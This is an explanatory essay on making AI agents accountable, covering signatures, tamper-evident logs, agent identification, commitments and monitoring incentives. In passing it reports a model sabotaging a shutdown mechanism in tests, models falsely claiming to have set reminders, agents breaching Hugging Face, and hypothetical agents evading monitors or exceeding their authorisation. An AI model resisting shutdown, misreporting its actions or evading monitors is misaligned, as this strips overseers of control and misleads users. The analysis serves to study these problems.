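A digital signature provides evidence of which agent signed a message. An agent has a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key.

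Suppose Rose and Bill each want to buy a theatre seat from a ticket-selling program.

1. The program publishes its public key and promises never to sign more than one reservation for the same seat on the same night.
2. It sends Rose a signed message that reserves seat 14 on Friday for her.
3. It sends Bill a signed message that reserves the same seat on the same night for him.
4. Rose and Bill compare messages and send both to a third party.
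5. The third party checks both signatures. It doesn't have to trust Rose or Bill, because neither could have forged them.
6. It concludes that the program broke its promise. A faulty network can lose, delay or repeat a message, but it can't sign a new one.

An honest program would never produce this pair of messages, even by chance. Holmström's lecture describes the same advantage in employment contracts. If a result is impossible when an employee works properly, the employer can punish it severely without risk to employees who work properly.

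The proof shows only that someone used the program's key twice. A thief might have stolen the key, or the operator might have run two copies of the program by mistake. The proof also doesn't settle whether the owner of the account should pay.

### Why silence doesn't

Suppose the program promises to send Rose her ticket by noon, and at noon she says it hasn't arrived. As with the missing parcel, the sender or the carrier may be at fault, but Rose may also be lying. A third party who knows only what Rose says can't tell these cases apart.

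The program could produce a signed ticket in the afternoon, but this wouldn't show that it sent the ticket before noon. Requiring a signed receipt from Rose doesn't solve the problem either, because if there is no receipt, the ticket may not have arrived or Rose may have refused to sign for it.

A missing message is better evidence of a violation if the network always delivers messages on time. *Accountability in Dynamic Networks* (Vilaça and Rodrigues, 2016) makes this assumption, so an agent that receives nothing from a neighbour knows that the neighbour sent nothing. But only the intended recipient sees the omission. The agents can therefore enforce cooperation only if the victim can inform a third agent who later interacts with the offender and can punish it. Vilaça and Rodrigues note that file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent may not meet this condition, because users with different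 interests rarely interact.

### Keeping records that agents can't rewrite

Rose and Bill can prove the double booking only if they compare messages. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) designed *PeerReview*, a system that makes such comparisons routine. Each computer keeps a log of every message it sends and receives. Every entry includes a short fingerprint, called a hash, that depends on all earlier entries. If the computer changes or deletes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match.

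Each computer attaches a signed fingerprint of its log to the messages it sends. If it keeps two versions of its log to show to different people, it will sign two different fingerprints for the same position. These fingerprints prove its guilt in the same way as the two reservations. Other computers, called witnesses, collect the fingerprints and inspect the log. They also run a correct copy of the software on the recorded inputs and check that it produces the recorded outputs, so they can catch a computer that keeps only one version of its log but has processed its inputs incorrectly.

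In *PeerReview*, if a computer doesn't answer a witness's request, the others suspect it until it answers and may refuse to deal with it in the meantime. They treat it as exposed only if they have proof of misconduct that anyone can check. Others may therefore refuse for a while to deal with an honest computer that has a slow connection, but nobody can produce proof against it.

These guarantees hold only if each computer has at least one honest witness and honest computers can eventually reach one another. The software must also produce the same output whenever it gets the same input. This could be hard to arrange for an agent built on a language model, which may answer the same question differently each time. The log would have to record enough about the agent's random choices for a witness to repeat them.

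A system can sometimes keep records without giving up privacy. Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011), in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, note that some systems require every participant to have a known, lasting identity, while others expose only those who break the rules. David Chaum and colleagues proposed an example of the second approach in 1988. Spending one of their electronic coins once reveals nothing about its owner, but spending it twice gives the bank enough information to identify the owner.

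### Finding the culprits when a group vote fails

Participants in a blockchain must agree on one history of transactions. If two conflicting histories both become final, someone could spend the same money in each. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) describes a voting system intended to identify those responsible for such a failure. Participants called validators put up deposits and sign votes for checkpoints in the history. A checkpoint can become final only with votes from validators who hold at least two thirds of the deposits.

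Suppose there are 300 validators with equal deposits, and two conflicting checkpoints at the same height in the chain each receive 200 votes. That makes 400 votes from 300 validators, so at least 100 of them must have voted for both. The signatures on the votes prove which validators did, and each of those validators can lose its deposit.

The conflicting checkpoints may also be at different heights. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint to a later one, and a second rule forbids validators from signing a link that starts before and ends after another of their own links. Buterin and Griffith prove that two conflicting checkpoints can't both become final unless validators with at least a third of the deposits break one of the two rules. They call this property accountable safety. The system can still fail in this way, but if it does, there will be enough signed evidence to identify violators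 with at least a third of the deposits.

A validator that doesn't vote breaks neither rule, but if more than a third of validators go offline, no checkpoint can become final. Buterin and Griffith suggest gradually reducing the deposits of absent validators until those still voting hold two thirds of the total deposits. This penalty applies regardless of fault, so an honest validator with a broken connection also loses part of its deposit.

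Later work has shown that equally secure systems can differ in how much evidence they leave after a failure. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined how many culprits investigators could identify in several widely used methods of reaching agreement if too many participants cheated and the method failed. The number often depended on small details of implementation. For example, one method has a version with digital signatures and another with codes that two participants create from a shared secret key. The recipient of a code can tell that the message is genuine but can't prove it to anyone else, because the recipient could have created the same code. Investigators can therefore identify many of the culprits in the signed version but none in the other.

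Some methods tolerate cheating by almost half of the participants because they assume that every message arrives before a known deadline. Sheng and colleagues also found that if a majority cheats and such a method fails, there may be no way to prove who was responsible, even with every participant's records. Two groups can each claim that they followed the rules and that the other group's messages never arrived.

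## Who is responsible when a software agent can be copied or replaced?

The contradictory reservations prove that somebody used the ticket program's key twice. Suppose the theatre responds by closing the program's account. If the owner can open another account in a minute, and the copy of the program that sold the seat twice has already stopped running, neither of them loses anything. In the deterrence inequality, L includes only the loss to whoever decides whether to break the promise, however good the evidence is.

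When a person who sells tickets by hand breaks a promise to buyers, the same person made the promise and bears any sanction. When a software agent sells the tickets, these roles are divided. A developer trained the model behind the program, the owner gave the program instructions, and the program chose the buyers. A sanction deters a breach only if it falls on someone, or something, that could have prevented it.

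### Linking an action to a person or to a goal

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two ways of identifying an AI agent. "Thin" identification links each of its actions to a human principal, as banks must know which customer is behind a payment. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into units that each pursue a stable and coherent set of goals, so that the unit that chose an action can be penalized for it.

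They argue that thin identification is necessary but not enough. An owner may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even a careful owner may be unable to predict what an agent will do, and checking its every decision would defeat the purpose of having one. The law doesn't rely only on employers to prevent crimes by their staff, because employees know what they are planning and can easily stop themselves.

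Their argument for thick identification uses identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin behaves badly, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. Now suppose both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty does, or give Betty her property before a court can seize it. Punishing only one twin deters neither, so the law should treat this pair as a single agent and punish both.

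Suppose two programs are bidding for the same rare stamp on behalf of one collector. If the auction house bans only the program that broke its rules, the other can still buy the stamp, so the pair loses nothing. Banning both would prevent them from buying it. But banning one is ineffective only because either program can achieve the goal alone. If they were trying to make as much money as possible between them, a fine on either would reduce the total, and would deter both unless they could hide the money first.

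Thick identification is useful only if AI agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues think agents do, conscious or not, because a system that adapts to obstacles and costs will also adapt to a fine that gets in the way of its goal. This partly answers the objection by Ciliberto and colleagues that a legal duty gives a program no reason to comply. Kolt (2026) is more doubtful, warning in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

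There is little evidence about whether AI agents treat their copies as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by the research group Palisade, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. Models that already resisted did so more when Palisade told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. But the models may have reacted to either of those two claims, or to the message's alarming tone.

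### One model running as many instances

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* uses "instance" to mean a model together with one user's tools, memory and history of interactions. Thousands of instances can run on the same model for different users.

Suppose Rose's shopping program cheats Bill, and he refuses to deal with any program that uses the same model. Rose can switch to another model, while thousands of honest users lose the chance to trade with him. If she told the program to cheat, she should be sanctioned. But if programs using this model break promises whatever their users want, Rose can do little except stop using it, and only the developer can retrain it. An investigator could try to find out which explanation is right by running the model again with honest instructions, if enough of the program's original settings and memory survive.

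An instance of a software agent may exist for only one task, so a later sanction can't deter it unless its decisions take into account something that outlasts it, such as its owner's money.

Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder whose AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve the home internet connection. The copies consult programs from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of these programs connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. The records include its model and version number, but these don't identify who was using it.

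### One owner with many accounts

An owner can also present one agent as many. In a Sybil attack, a term from a 2002 paper by John Douceur, someone creates many false identities to undermine a network. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using fake accounts to stream computer-generated music.

Having many accounts makes it easier to escape a ban, though how much easier depends on what a new account costs. It also undermines checks that give each agent one vote. In *AgentCity*'s majority vote, an owner who secretly controls two of the three agents has a majority without persuading anyone to collude. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* avoids this problem by weighting votes by deposit size, so an owner who divides one deposit among a hundred accounts gains no voting power.

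In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker can copy models and register valid identities at almost no cost. Checking identities one at a time won't expose this attack, because each may be valid. The paper proposes linking every agent to a human principal. To enforce a limit of one vote per owner, a service must then be able to tell when two agents have the same principal, though it doesn't need to know who that is.

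The owner might respond by paying other people to register agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls someone who stands in for the responsible party a straw principal. An investigation can then correctly identify the person who registered an agent, even though that person had no say in what it did.

### An agent that hires other agents

Suppose Rose's program promises Bill a parcel by Friday and hires a second program to arrange delivery. The second hires a third, which keeps the money and sends nothing. Bill can prove that Rose's program made the promise, but he may not know that the third program exists.

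Kolt lists as unsettled whether an AI agent may delegate its work and who should be liable for the harm. One answer is to hold Rose to her program's promise, whichever other programs it hired. Bill would need no evidence about those programs, and Rose would have reason to choose them carefully and to recover her loss from whichever one failed. This avoids the problem Holmström found in teams, because one party bears the whole loss instead of a share of it.

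Holding the first agent responsible for the agents it delegates to won't work if it and its owner have nothing to lose. A dishonest owner could also use delegation to hide a breach. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that an agent could divide a harmful task among several sub-agents, and suggests identifiers that link each sub-agent to the agent that created it. Existing tools don't do this reliably. A login token for one website doesn't link a program to its activity on other websites or to the agent that created it. Internet addresses can change, and several users may share one.

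Owners may also deny that they authorized an agent's action. Ramil and colleagues propose that each agent carry a signed permission from a human principal, with an expiry date and limits on what the agent may do. The owner can't then plausibly disown an action within those limits, and a trading partner can refuse a request that exceeds them.

### An agent whose model changes after the promise

A seller could build a good record with a reliable model and then secretly replace it with one that cheats. The agent's identifier would still be valid. Ramil and colleagues propose recording a fingerprint of the declared model and comparing the agent's later behaviour with what that model should do. The fingerprint identifies only the declared model, so detecting a replacement depends on the comparison, which works only if the two models behave differently while someone is checking. A model that behaves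 normally until one very large sale would pass every check before that sale.

Most changes to an agent are innocent, such as when developers update its model, its owner rewrites its instructions, or it accumulates memories. Arbel and colleagues compare this with the ship of Theseus, whose planks sailors replace one by one until none of the originals is left. Rose owes Bill the parcel whichever model her program runs on, so these changes don't affect her liability. They can matter when a sanction is aimed at the program's own goals. If the new model has different goals, penalizing it for the old model's violation would be like punishing Anna for what Betty did.

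A company remains bound by its contracts when its staff leave, and Arbel and colleagues want to extend this to AI agents. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate, so outsiders wouldn't have to work out how many agents were running it or what goals each had.

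The programs in charge would have good reason to share the certificate only with others with the same goals, since anyone else could spend the A-corp's money or get it fined. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that chose badly to run out of money and computing power. Those that survived would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and a fine would deter them. This prediction holds only if AI agents depend on what their A-corp owns. A program that could get computing power elsewhere would lose little when its A-corp paid a fine.

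Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) doubt that AI agents need legal personhood, because existing liability, property and company law can hold people accountable for what their agents do. They also worry that owners would use the new legal persons to avoid liability. Argentina's Congress is nevertheless considering a bill to create something like an A-corp, and a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026.

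### What each form of identification proves

Most proposals concentrate on thin identification. They differ in what they establish and in who finds it out.

| Method | What it establishes | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID linked to an owner | That this is the same agent as before, and that it has a verified owner | Anyone who deals with the agent |
| Registration | Who must answer for the agent, and what it may do | The registry, and others with permission or legal authority |
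| Tracing through the model's provider | Which customer account ran the agent in a particular interaction | The provider, and an authorized investigator |
| Pseudonym with a legal procedure for opening it | Which verified person registered the agent | An authority that obtains records from every body holding part of the link |

An agent ID needs cryptographic protection, such as the keys described earlier, or another program could copy it. Its value also depends on how many people adopt the same system, because other parties have to recognise the ID.

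Hadfield and colleagues describe a registration scheme that came out of a workshop in August 2026. An owner registers an agent with a third party and receives an identifier for it. Like a number plate, the identifier means little to a passer-by, but the registry can link it to a person or company. The registry also holds a profile listing the agent's underlying models, its owner and what the owner has authorized it to do. Someone making a small purchase from the agent might ignore this information, while a bank might ask for proof of authority before transferring a large sum. Because owners can copy, split and merge agents, the records must also show how agents descend from one another. They must work for agents that last 20 milliseconds and for agents that last 20 years.

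Registration doesn't help a victim whose attacker never registered. Crosley (2026), in *AI Agent Ownership Is the Trust Primitive*, describes a method for such cases that Chocron and colleagues proposed in May 2026. The victim sees what the agent does, and the company hosting its model sees which account is using the model, but neither sees both. The method connects the two:

1. An authorized investigator puts a distinctive marker, such as an unusual phrase or filename, into material that the agent is likely to read.
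2. The agent passes the material to its model.
3. The company that hosts the model searches its logs from around that time for the marker.
4. The marker leads to a session, and the session leads to a customer account.

An attacker can try to filter out markers, but may also remove information the agent needs. In one experiment Crosley reports, an agent carrying out cyberattacks normally solved 51% of its tasks, but only 9% when its operator filtered aggressively. Filenames still left usable evidence 77% of the time.

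This method works only if the agent is still active and uses a model that another company hosts. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computers leaves no logs with a provider. The method also identifies only an account, so someone still has to establish who was using it.

Tracing can be slow even when the operator cooperates. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, and it announced publicly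 on 21 July that its models were behind the breach (OpenAI, 2026). A week's delay matters little when the sanction falls on a company, but an agent instance may no longer exist by then.

### Can an agent be accountable if its owner is anonymous?

Tying agents to people has drawbacks even if nobody misbehaves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that the loss of anonymity can endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make others less willing to express unusual ideas. If a registry leaks, attackers can use it to find valuable targets. According to He and colleagues, individuals and small businesses have good reason not to reveal themselves to every platform their agents use, because platforms can exploit this information.

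They reply that an agent can be linked to a person without telling anyone who that person is. They describe a Chinese national system in which the Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which agents they own. The State Information Center, another government body, knows which pseudonym each agent belongs to but not whose pseudonym it is. Platforms and trading partners hold neither half of the record. If an agent causes harm, its signature on the harmful request identifies it, and an authority with the legal power to demand both halves can then find the owner.

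He and colleagues wrote their paper before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no results from use. Two of the four authors work for organizations that help run the system. He and colleagues acknowledge that no mathematical barrier prevents a government that can compel both agencies from identifying anyone. The division does give each agency a record of the demand. The division therefore addresses the worry about platforms much better than the worry about governments, and a whistleblower who fears the state gains little from it.

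Privacy also limits what the system can prove. Services can ask for a signature once per session, with every request or with every message. More frequent signatures make more actions traceable but let a service connect more of what an agent does. The Chinese system uses one signature per request, and services that don't need accountability can accept requests without any. The system also gives each service a different pseudonym for the same person. This stops services from combining their records, but one service can't use the pseudonym to recognise an owner whom another has banned.

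A sanction doesn't always require identifying the agent's owner. If the owner has posted a deposit large enough to deter a breach, a contract program can confiscate it when a breach occurs. The victim needs to find the owner only when the harm exceeds the deposit.

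## What must a commitment specify before a breach can be measured?

A contract program can confiscate a deposit for a breach only if it can detect the breach. Whether a breach has occurred depends on what the agent promised. If a parcel arrives on Saturday, the seller has broken a promise to deliver it by Friday but not a promise to deliver it by Monday. The parties need to set the standard in advance, because a standard chosen afterwards couldn't have guided the seller, and each side would choose the one that suited it.

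### The parts of a promise

Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* describes a commitment as a relationship between a debtor, who makes the promise, and a creditor, who receives it. The debtor owes the promised action once some condition comes true. The commitment also has a setting, such as eBay, which might penalize a seller who doesn't deliver. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes a time window and a way to release the debtor.

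Suppose Rose's sales program sends Bill an offer on Monday.

| Part | In this promise |
|---|---|
| Debtor | Rose, through her program |
| Creditor | Bill |
| Triggering condition | Bill pays 30 euros by noon on Tuesday |
| Promised action | A courier hands the parcel to someone at Bill's address |
| Deadline | Friday at 6 p.m. |
| Release | Bill tells the program that he no longer wants the parcel |

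The offer creates the commitment, but Rose doesn't owe Bill a parcel until he pays. If he doesn't pay by Tuesday noon, the offer lapses and nobody has broken a promise. If he pays on time, there are three possible outcomes. If the courier delivers the parcel by the deadline, Rose has kept her promise. If Bill changes his mind on Wednesday and releases her, she has neither kept nor broken it. If Friday evening comes with no parcel and no release, she is in breach.

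The program might also try to cancel on Wednesday. Venkatraman and Singh distinguish this from a release because the debtor is the one withdrawing. Their rules can allow a cancellation but attach a new commitment to it, such as a refund. The rules also let a debtor pass a commitment to another agent, and a creditor transfer the right to receive what was promised. In either case, the other party must get a message about the change. Otherwise, Bill might pursue the wrong seller, or Rose might send the parcel to the wrong buyer.

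The creditor can be someone other than the person who benefits. If Rose hires a courier to take a parcel to Bill, the courier owes the delivery to Rose. Custom may also decide whether a message is a promise. Singh points out that a stockbroker's price quote usually reports the stock's last trading price, while a shop's quote may be an offer to sell at the quoted price.

### Testing compliance from messages

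Venkatraman and Singh wanted a test that would work on agents whose makers keep their designs secret, so it uses only the messages an agent sends and receives, not its beliefs or intentions. Singh shows why intentions are a poor guide with the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has promised every passenger a seat, although it can't intend to board all 120. It breaks some of those promises only if more than 100 passengers turn up, and it does so even if it sincerely expected fewer.

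The test compares an agent's messages with the rules of the transaction. In Venkatraman and Singh's example, an auctioneer who announces a price for a bucket of fish commits himself to sell at that price if exactly one bidder says yes. A bidder who says yes commits herself to pay if she gets the fish. If several bidders say yes, the auctioneer may raise the price instead of selling.

If a bidder takes the fish and doesn't pay, the auctioneer can establish the breach from his own records, because she owed the payment to him. But if the auctioneer raises the price after a bidder says yes, she can't tell whether he has cheated, because she may not know whether anyone else said yes. The bidders can find out by comparing their messages, or the market can make everyone shout their bids.

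A deadline needs a clock that both parties accept. Messages may arrive out of order, so each agent counts its own steps and attaches to every message the latest count it has for each agent. These counts show whether one message could have influenced another, but not whether either came before 6 p.m. on Friday. The fish market's rules require only that the auctioneer "eventually" supply the fish. This works if the market closes at some point, but otherwise he could always claim that the fish was on its way.

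The method assumes that every message arrives and that nobody forges the counts. It also treats the delivery of fish and money as messages, so it can't settle a dispute about whether either one arrived. Venkatraman and Singh note that their test can prove that an agent is faulty but not that it will always comply, since a record without violations shows only that the agent kept its promises on the occasions observed.

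### Promises that an agent can't carry out

Agents sometimes make promises they have no way to keep, which Tang and colleagues call empty commitments. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to run again until the user writes. An agent may also lack the necessary tool, or promise something on behalf of a person it can't instruct, as in "a colleague will call you back". Anyone who knows the agent's tools can identify the problem without waiting for the deadline.

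Tang and colleagues gave AI models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks, and varied whether the models had tools for scheduling, remembering or passing work to people. Four fairly small models that anyone can download failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about what they could do after replying. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in another 8.7%.

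With a scheduling tool, the failure rate fell to 14.8%. In some of the remaining failures, the model could have kept its promise by using the tool. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies, and the table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model what it can do after replying | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
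| Instructing it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking replies and rewriting those that fail | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Telling a model about its limits made it more honest when it couldn't help, but didn't make it use a tool it had. Rewriting worked best, although even that removed the promise without setting the reminder.

The 45.9% failure rate depends on which requests were tested, so it doesn't estimate how often chatbots do this in ordinary use. The researchers wrote templates for just over half of the requests, and these produced failures 51.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands. The automatic checker also flagged some replies that human reviewers considered acceptable, but the failure rate is still at least 31.5% after discounting all such cases. OpenAI's larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed only 4.4% of the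 time without tools, but it also judged all the responses, including its own.

The checker's standard for keeping a promise was also lenient. It required the model to call the right kind of tool but didn't check the details, so a reminder set for the wrong day would have passed.

### What the parties know and what a court can check

Even a feasible promise may be hard to enforce. Suppose Rose promises Bill ripe peaches but delivers hard ones, and both of them can tell. Economists call this fact observable because both parties know it. It is verifiable only if they can prove it to an outsider, and the peaches will have rotted by the time a court hears the case. A promised refund for unripe peaches then has little effect, because Rose can deny that the peaches were hard and Bill can demand a refund for ripe ones.

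The buyer and seller could agree to have an inspector measure the peaches' sugar content on delivery. That would make one aspect of ripeness verifiable, but the inspector costs money and the peaches could be sweet but bruised. The parties also can't foresee everything that might go wrong. For these reasons, contracts usually remain incomplete, meaning they don't specify what should happen in every situation.

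Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that the owner of an asset decides any matter that a contract about it leaves open. If Rose rents part of her warehouse to Bill and the contract doesn't mention the roof, she decides whether to put solar panels on it.

Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, studied a buyer and a seller who learn only after signing how much a trade is worth to each of them. A court can see whether they traded, but if they didn't, it can't tell which one refused. The contract can therefore set one payment for trading and another for not trading, but it can't fine the one who refused.

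In both papers, gaps in the contract can discourage investment. Suppose Rose could spend 10 on new packing equipment that would make her trade with Bill worth 16 more. The contract doesn't mention the equipment, so they would bargain over the extra value afterwards and split it equally. Rose would spend 10 and get back 8, so she doesn't buy it, even though together they would have gained 6.

A contract program may be able to verify even less than a court, because it can act only on the data that reaches it. It can confirm a payment made on the same blockchain, but it must rely on somebody's report for the taste of a peach.

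### Promising speed and promising effort

A company that sells answers from an AI model might promise to answer 95% of each month's requests within two seconds. The contract would still have to specify whose clock is used, when the two seconds begin and what happens if the customer's own connection fails. Both parties could then calculate the same figure from the same log.

The company might instead promise to make a good-faith effort to answer well. This is closer to what the customer wants, but whether the answer is right doesn't prove whether the company tried, since it could try and still get a hard question wrong, or answer correctly without trying.

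One solution is to promise a procedure. Singh gives the example of a paramedic who treats a patient with apparent heart failure. If he gives the prescribed dose of the recommended drug, he has done what his organization requires, even if the patient dies. The AI company could similarly promise to run two specified checks on every answer. An auditor could confirm that it ran them, but the company would keep its promise even if it ignored an obvious mistake that neither check was designed to catch.

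Rewarding only what the customer can measure may leave the customer worse off. Suppose the company has ten engineers, five working on speed and five on accuracy. Each engineer is worth 3 to the customer when working on speed and 5 on accuracy. The customer then offers a bonus for speed alone, and the company moves everyone to speed. The customer gains 15 from faster answers but loses 25 from less accurate ones, a net loss of 10 before paying the bonus.

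Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that when tasks compete for an agent's attention, it can be better to reward the measurable task only weakly or not at all. The same applies to penalties. A company that faces a large fine for slow answers might reply to every hard question within two seconds by saying "I'll get back to you".

### Paying agents to look for violations

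A clear standard is useful only if somebody checks whether agents meet it, and checking takes effort. In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) examine a website where agents post content and check one another's posts. An agent pays one token to post. It can earn tokens by checking posts, but only when it finds one that breaks the rules. The site discards that post before anyone else sees it. The site doesn't use fines, because an agent could avoid them by leaving and returning under another name.

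Suppose first that agents break the rules only by accident, in one post out of five. The reward for finding a bad post is then five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of posting. Agents running short of tokens volunteer to check. Alechina and colleagues prove that, if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, there is an approximate equilibrium in which somebody checks every post and no bad post appears. The same rules allow an equilibrium in which nobody checks.

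Perfect enforcement becomes impossible when agents break the rules on purpose:

1. Suppose checkers catch every bad post.
2. Posting something bad is then pointless, so nobody does it.
3. Checkers find nothing and earn nothing, so they stop checking.
4. Agents can now get away with bad posts, so they start making them again.

Perfect enforcement is therefore not an equilibrium, but the site can make violations arbitrarily rare. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth 2 if it appears. If the site has half of all posts checked, a bad post is also worth 1 on average, so agents have no reason to prefer either kind. To keep bad posts at 1% of the total, the site pays checkers 100 tokens for each one they find and adjusts how often it asks for checks. If bad posts rise to 2%, it has 75% of posts checked, which makes a bad post worth less on average than a good one. If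 they fall to 0.5%, it stops the checks until bad posts become more common. At the 1% target, half of the bad posts go unchecked, so one post in 200 is a violation that appears on the site.

This impossibility result depends on paying checkers only for what they find. If the site secretly planted bad posts of its own, checkers would have something to find even when every agent behaved well. Airports test security staff this way. Planting posts would change the game that Alechina and colleagues analyse, and the site would have to pay for it.

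Their results also assume that a checker always recognises a bad post and can easily prove it to others. The results cover rules that forbid a single action, not a promise like Rose's, which involves a payment, a delivery and a deadline. Their simulations show that tokens circulate as predicted among as few as 1,000 agents, but don't test whether real agents would volunteer to check.

### Rules that depend on judgement

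Many rules don't allow such clear proof. An encyclopedia may require balanced articles, for example, but reasonable editors may disagree about whether a particular article is balanced. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) handles these cases by replacing the single checker with a randomly chosen committee. The site publishes a post only if more than half of the committee accepts it.

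Nobody can prove that a committee member read the post, so the payments depend on whether members agree. A member who votes against the committee's decision pays the author one token. A member who votes with it gets nothing if the post is accepted and a reward from the author if the post is rejected. If one post in ten is bad, this reward is just under nine tokens. A member who rejected everything without reading it would win the reward about one time in ten and lose one token the other nine times, gaining nothing overall, while a member who reads carefully earns tokens overall.

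But if every member accepted everything without reading it, they would also always agree, and no single member would gain by starting to read. Alechina and colleagues expect honest checking to prevail because most members want the rules to work.

A committee can be much more reliable than its members. If each member misjudges one post in ten, independently of the others, a committee of ten accepts about one bad post in 7,000 and rejects about one good post in 600. The second rate is higher because a tie counts as a rejection. Alechina and colleagues give a limit of one in 2,000 for both kinds of error, which is too low for good posts. Both error rates would be far higher if the members tended to make the same mistakes, as AI agents running on the same model might.

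Agents in this version sometimes misjudge their own posts, so checkers have something to find even if nobody breaks the rules on purpose. This removes the problem that made perfect enforcement impossible. When an agent judges its own posts correctly 95% of the time and the committee almost never errs, the agent gains from deliberately posting something bad only if that post is worth about 19 times as much as a good one. Accidental violations still occur, and a few will get past the committee.

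### Drift that no single action reveals

Sometimes every action is acceptable and only the pattern has changed. Suppose Bill authorizes a program to manage his email. At first it mostly reads messages, but over several months it shifts to mostly sending them. Bill's security software permits both reading and sending, so it never raises an alarm.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, claims to prove that software checking each action separately against fixed rules can never determine whether an agent still behaves as it did when someone authorized it. The argument is that the original standard concerns the agent's conduct as a whole. There will therefore be two records that break no rule, only one of which meets the standard, and the software will give the same result for both.

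The theorem is false as stated, because it requires only that the original standard permits some conduct and forbids some. Suppose Bill authorized the program on the single condition that it never deletes a message, and his software raises an alarm whenever it does. If no alarm sounds, the program has met the original standard. Fernandez's proof takes a record that violates the standard, replaces every forbidden action with a permitted one, and assumes that the result still violates the standard. In Bill's case, replacing each deletion with a permitted action produces a record that meets the standard.

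The conclusion follows if the standard includes something the rules don't check, but then it is almost true by definition. It also doesn't show that rules can't detect drift. Bill could forbid the program to send more than 20 messages a day, just as a bank limits daily withdrawals. Fernandez considers only software that ignores such totals, arguing that every practical system judges actions one at a time, but spending and rate limits are common. Fernandez does acknowledge that software with access to the original standard would avoid the problem.

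Fernandez's proposed monitor records an agent's first 50 actions and scores how far its later behaviour departs from them. The score combines which tools the agent uses, how risky they are and how far it delegates its work. In three simulations of 300 steps, the agent began to drift at step 50, and the score crossed the alarm threshold between 80 and 208 steps later. The rule-based software never raised an alarm, and could not have, because the simulated agent had no forbidden tools and never reached the limit on delegation. Another test used a common framework for building AI agents, with a script choosing the tools in place of a language model.

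These experiments show how quickly the score rises when an agent drifts, but not how often it would raise a false alarm about an agent that hasn't drifted. The detection gap depends on both. Fernandez also acknowledges that an agent might evade the monitor by drifting in ways that keep its score low.

The simulations give a reason to keep the original record. A rival monitor compared the agent with the agent's own recent behaviour, so the baseline drifted with the agent. In one simulation, the monitor's score rose to 0.39 and then fell to 0.27, although the agent was still moving away from its original behaviour.

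Drift is a breach only if the agent's promise covered it. If Bill's program promised only to avoid certain tools, he can't fairly penalize it for sending more messages. For the increase to count as a breach, he and the program's provider would have to agree at the outset on a baseline, how to measure departures from it, and how large a departure to allow. They would also need a way to change the baseline by agreement. Otherwise, the program would be in breach if Bill asked it to handle more of his correspondence.

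## What makes a violation costly, and who imposes the cost?

Even if Bill can prove that Rose's program broke its promise, Rose loses nothing until somebody acts against her. A court can order her to pay damages, which compensate Bill for what the breach cost him. A contract program can confiscate a deposit she posted beforehand, or a marketplace can exclude her.

| Sanction | When the violator loses | The most it can lose | What honest agents pay |
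|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | After the victim has brought and won a claim | Whatever it owns that a court can seize | Legal costs, and damages if the court makes a mistake |
| Forfeited deposit | As soon as somebody establishes a breach | The deposit | The use of the money in the meantime, and the deposit itself after a mistaken finding |
| Exclusion | Gradually, as it misses business it would have done | The value of staying, less what it can earn elsewhere | Lost business after a mistaken finding |

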